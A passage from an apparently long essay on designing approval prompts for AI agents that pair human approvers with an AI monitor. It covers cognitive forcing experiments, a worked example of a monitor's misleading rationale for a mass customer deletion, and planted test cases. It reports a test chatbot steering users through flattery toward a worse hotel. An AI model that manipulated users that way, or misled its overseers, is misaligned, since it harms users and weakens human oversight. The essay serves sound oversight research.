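Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's mistakes, but it made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing led people to drop wrong suggestions more often than right ones, but right suggestions were three times as common.

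This trade-off would be worse with a more accurate adviser. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Forcing could still be worthwhile for approvals, where one harmful action may do more damage than many wrongful denials.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than waiting. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the order more directly. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt, correctly for the first two and wrongly for the third. One group confirmed or modified the AI's rating before giving their own judgement,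 and the other group gave their own judgement first. Across two experiments, wrong ratings reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging.

Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and press one button to confirm it or another to change it. This is much like an approval prompt that shows the monitor's verdict at the top. Officials agree with the rating 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners rated as high risk reoffend.

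### One database deletion under two procedures

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove the test accounts from a shop's customer database. The agent proposes a command that deletes every customer whose email address contains "test". The command would delete 4,312 customers, but the developer remembers creating only about 200 test accounts. The rest are real people whose addresses contain names such as Testa or words such as "greatest".

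The monitor has missed the problem, and its note is true but leaves out the important fact. The note reads: "Allow. You asked to remove test accounts, and the command deletes only addresses containing 'test'." Both procedures below show the approver the same request, command, number of rows and note.

| Step | Rationale first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approver reads the note. They know that the monitor approves and why, but have not seen the command. | The approver reads the request, the command and the number of rows. They can compare 4,312 with the 200 accounts they remember. |
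| 2 | They see the command and the number of rows. They now have every fact, but also a ready explanation of why the command is fine. | They record "allow" or "deny" without knowing the monitor's view. |
| 3 | They decide. The record shows only their final answer. | They read the note and learn whether the monitor agrees with them. |
| 4 | – | They keep or change their answer. The record shows both answers. |

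Both approvers end up with the same facts. If the judgement-first approver noticed the number of rows, the note gives them no reason to change their mind, because it doesn't explain the extra 4,112 customers. If they missed it, the monitor's agreement may make them more confident in the mistake.

Neither procedure gives the reviewer information that the prompt leaves out. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. The number of rows helps with the first question, but the prompt doesn't mention a backup, so the reviewer can't tell from it whether the action can be undone.

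The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of what judging first might gain and lose. Approvers in that example caught 50% of unsafe actions unaided, but only 20% when a rationale wrongly told them to allow the action. Judging first would therefore catch more of the monitor's misses if approvers kept more than 40% of their correct denials after reading the rationale. Physicians in the dermatology trial described earlier also judged first, and they kept 31 of the 48 correct answers they had given when the model was wrong. At that rate, approvers would catch about 32% of the monitor's misses.

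But people who have already committed to a judgment may also resist good advice. In the same trial, physicians switched to the model's correct answer in only 110 of the 171 cases where they had first been wrong. If approvers did the same, they would deny about 82% of the unsafe actions that the monitor correctly flagged, compared with 95% in the rationale-first example. With a monitor that flags 90% of unsafe actions, approvers would stop about 77% of all unsafe actions if they judged first and 87.5% if they read the rationale first. These totals mix invented numbers with medical ones, so they aren't a forecast, but they show how a procedure could help approvers catch more of the monitor's mistakes and still let more harmful actions through.

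Recording the approver's first answer would also let the system block an action if either that answer or the monitor's verdict was "deny". With the same invented numbers, this would stop 95% of unsafe actions but also block about 12% of safe ones, compared with 3.3% when the rationale is shown first. It would help much less if people and the monitor missed the same unsafe actions, or if people caught very few, as in Anthropic's trial.

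Judging first also takes effort. Hossain and colleagues varied what approvers saw, not the order, but their results suggest how much effort it takes to read the evidence properly. People rated their workload at 27 out of 100 with the basic prompt and at 43 or 44 with the two fullest displays. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having overseers of agents record their own view first, partly so that it can be analyzed later, but they did not test this.

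### When forcing fails

Later studies of cognitive forcing have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. Writing first did not reduce the harm from the AI's fabricated content, and participants relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it. They had found the step too much work, so they may have relied on the AI more to compensate for the extra effort. An approver who has to reason carefully about every database command might likewise pay less attention to the next ordinary prompt.

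*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing with a separate monitor. It had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A second language model monitored every conversation, but only two of the five groups saw its warnings. When it flagged possible manipulation in those groups, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the person to reconsider. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

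People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time with no warning, 53.7% with a warning they could dismiss and 63.0% with a warning they had to reply to. Only the dismissible warning produced a statistically significant reduction. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that it helped. Any reply was accepted, so some people may have typed a few words just to get past the warning.

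Half of the people without an intervention chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warning. This is encouraging for monitors in general. However, the measure covers only decisions in which the chatbot was steering people, so it can't show whether the warnings also made them reject harmless suggestions.

Agents often present a plan before they act. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on such plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. Before giving their final judgement, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds and some answered neither.

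People who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes to the plan, but not significantly fewer than those who answered no questions. But in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging the AI's work correctly were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. These conflicting results give little reason to add the assumption questions to an agent's plans.

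People in the meal experiment didn't trust or like the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice, although a common objection to forcing is that people dislike it. They did rate the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. Those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to review an AI's grades for 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

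Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. They did when choosing the best swap, but both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

The more serious worry is that people will come to treat the forcing step itself as routine. These experiments were too short to settle this. The meal task had 24 scored questions, and the first courtroom experiment had three cases. Hospital software often makes doctors give a reason for overriding an alert, and they still override most alerts, so a compulsory text box doesn't guarantee thought. A 30-second wait on each of the 720 approval requests in OpenAI's snapshot would also add six hours in total.

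*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* recommends requiring extra effort from people only when the AI isn't highly confident. That would reduce the burden, but it wouldn't help with a monitor's confident mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that on deception tasks, a model's confidence may be almost unrelated to whether it is right.

### Showing the rationale only on request

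A prompt could also hide the monitor's rationale until the approver clicks a button. People who ask for a reason may read it more carefully, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their first idea. Their on-request design hid both the AI's suggestion and the explanation. If a prompt displayed "low risk" and hid only the reasons, the approver would still see the verdict first and could anchor on it.

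Hiding the verdict too would avoid that problem, but hurried approvers might never click the button. They would then get no more help than the testers in Anthropic's trial, who approved most of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting people who oversee agents choose whether and when to see an AI's output, so that they keep the ability to work without it. This proposal is also untested for agents.

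Designers could also show only part of the rationale. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected mistakes in short texts. Participants saw an AI's suggestion with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. For the database deletion, a partial rationale might say "This command deletes 4,312 customers" and leave the approver to judge whether that is too many.

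### Reasons for and against

Even after a delay, most forcing designs explain only the AI's own answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises them for this and proposes that systems instead help people weigh the evidence for and against the options they are considering. A two-sided note on the database deletion might say that the command fits the request but that 4,312 is a surprisingly large number of test accounts.

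People may also lose confidence in correct advice, as happened in DeepMind's debate condition. If a monitor is right 95% of the time, giving equal space to both sides hides that accuracy from the approver, who would have to decide which side to believe using the arguments alone.

This loss may be avoidable. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy. On the deletion prompt, a monitor that had spotted the problem might write: "You may expect this to remove only test accounts, but it also matches real customers whose addresses contain 'test'." This is more focused than a debate because it addresses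 one likely misunderstanding, and it still takes a position. But people with better skills may still miss the AI's mistakes, and a monitor that shared the misunderstanding couldn't correct it.

Xu and colleagues ran the closest test on agents, using a small set of transcripts, but they showed people two candidate answers rather than arguments for and against approving an action.

### Questions and flags in place of statements

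A monitor could also ask a question instead of stating a reason. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. People recognised flawed statements more accurately when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated the explanation or when they had no help.

The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the result doesn't show whether questions protect people from a mistaken adviser. A question can mislead too, because it directs attention. If the monitor asked "Do you still need any of these test accounts?", the approver might think about the test accounts and never wonder whether the command matched any other accounts.

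The warnings in *AI Watchdog* were also phrased as questions, which people could dismiss. In a 28-turn conversation, the monitor typically raised about four warnings where the researchers had planned no manipulation, and it missed about one of the ten planned attempts. Despite these errors, the warnings helped people resist the chatbot. But no group received the same warnings as plain statements, so the benefit may have come from being warned rather than from the question format.

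Wording also mattered in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, where 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Recommendations from a biased AI influenced their choices, but their decisions remained unbiased when the same AI only flagged a risk of violence. This suggests that a monitor's mistakes may do less harm if it describes a risk without telling the approver what to do. But this wording could also weaken its correct warnings, since people may have remained unbiased because they ignored the flags.

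### Planted test cases

Airport security uses a different method to keep screeners alert. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners practice with threats they almost never see, and lets their employers measure how many they miss.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the extra misses to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target, not a loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed, but short periods of retraining with many targets and full feedback helped people keep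 a better threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output. If an overseer misses them, the organisation could give that person a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's trial used planted commands to measure approvers' performance, but nobody appears to have tested whether giving approvers feedback on planted commands improves their later decisions.

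One objection to planted cases is that they make unsafe actions seem more common than they are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 real actions are unsafe, approvers have the sensitivity assumed earlier (a d′ of 1.28), and approving an unsafe action is ten times as harmful as denying a safe one. With the best threshold, approvers would catch about one of the ten unsafe actions and wrongly deny about seven safe ones. Now suppose the company adds 42 planted unsafe cases, making about 5% of all prompts unsafe, and the approvers adjust their threshold to match. They would catch five or six of the ten real unsafe actions but wrongly deny about 126 safe ones. At the same ten-to-one ratio, the extra denials would do more harm than the extra catches prevented.

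Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrongful denial wastes only a few seconds and a wrongful approval can destroy a customer database, the wrongful approval may be far more than ten times as harmful, and the lower threshold would be better. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that feedback raises d′ by teaching people what dangerous commands look like. Anthropic's trial suggests that real approvers may not start from a sensible threshold.

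Telling people to expect mistakes is easier, but it doesn't always work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, messages about an AI's errors led people to follow fewer of its wrong recommendations in two experiments. In a third, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while they were using the AI, but it made them less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone.

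The monitor's note also affects what a planted case measures. If the note recommends denial, an approver can pass the test by following it. To test whether approvers catch the monitor's mistakes, a company would have to pair a dangerous action with a persuasive but mistaken reason to allow it. Approvers who learned about such tests might trust the monitor less even when it was right. The company would also need many of these cases to measure an approver's catch rate precisely. If someone caught 10 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.
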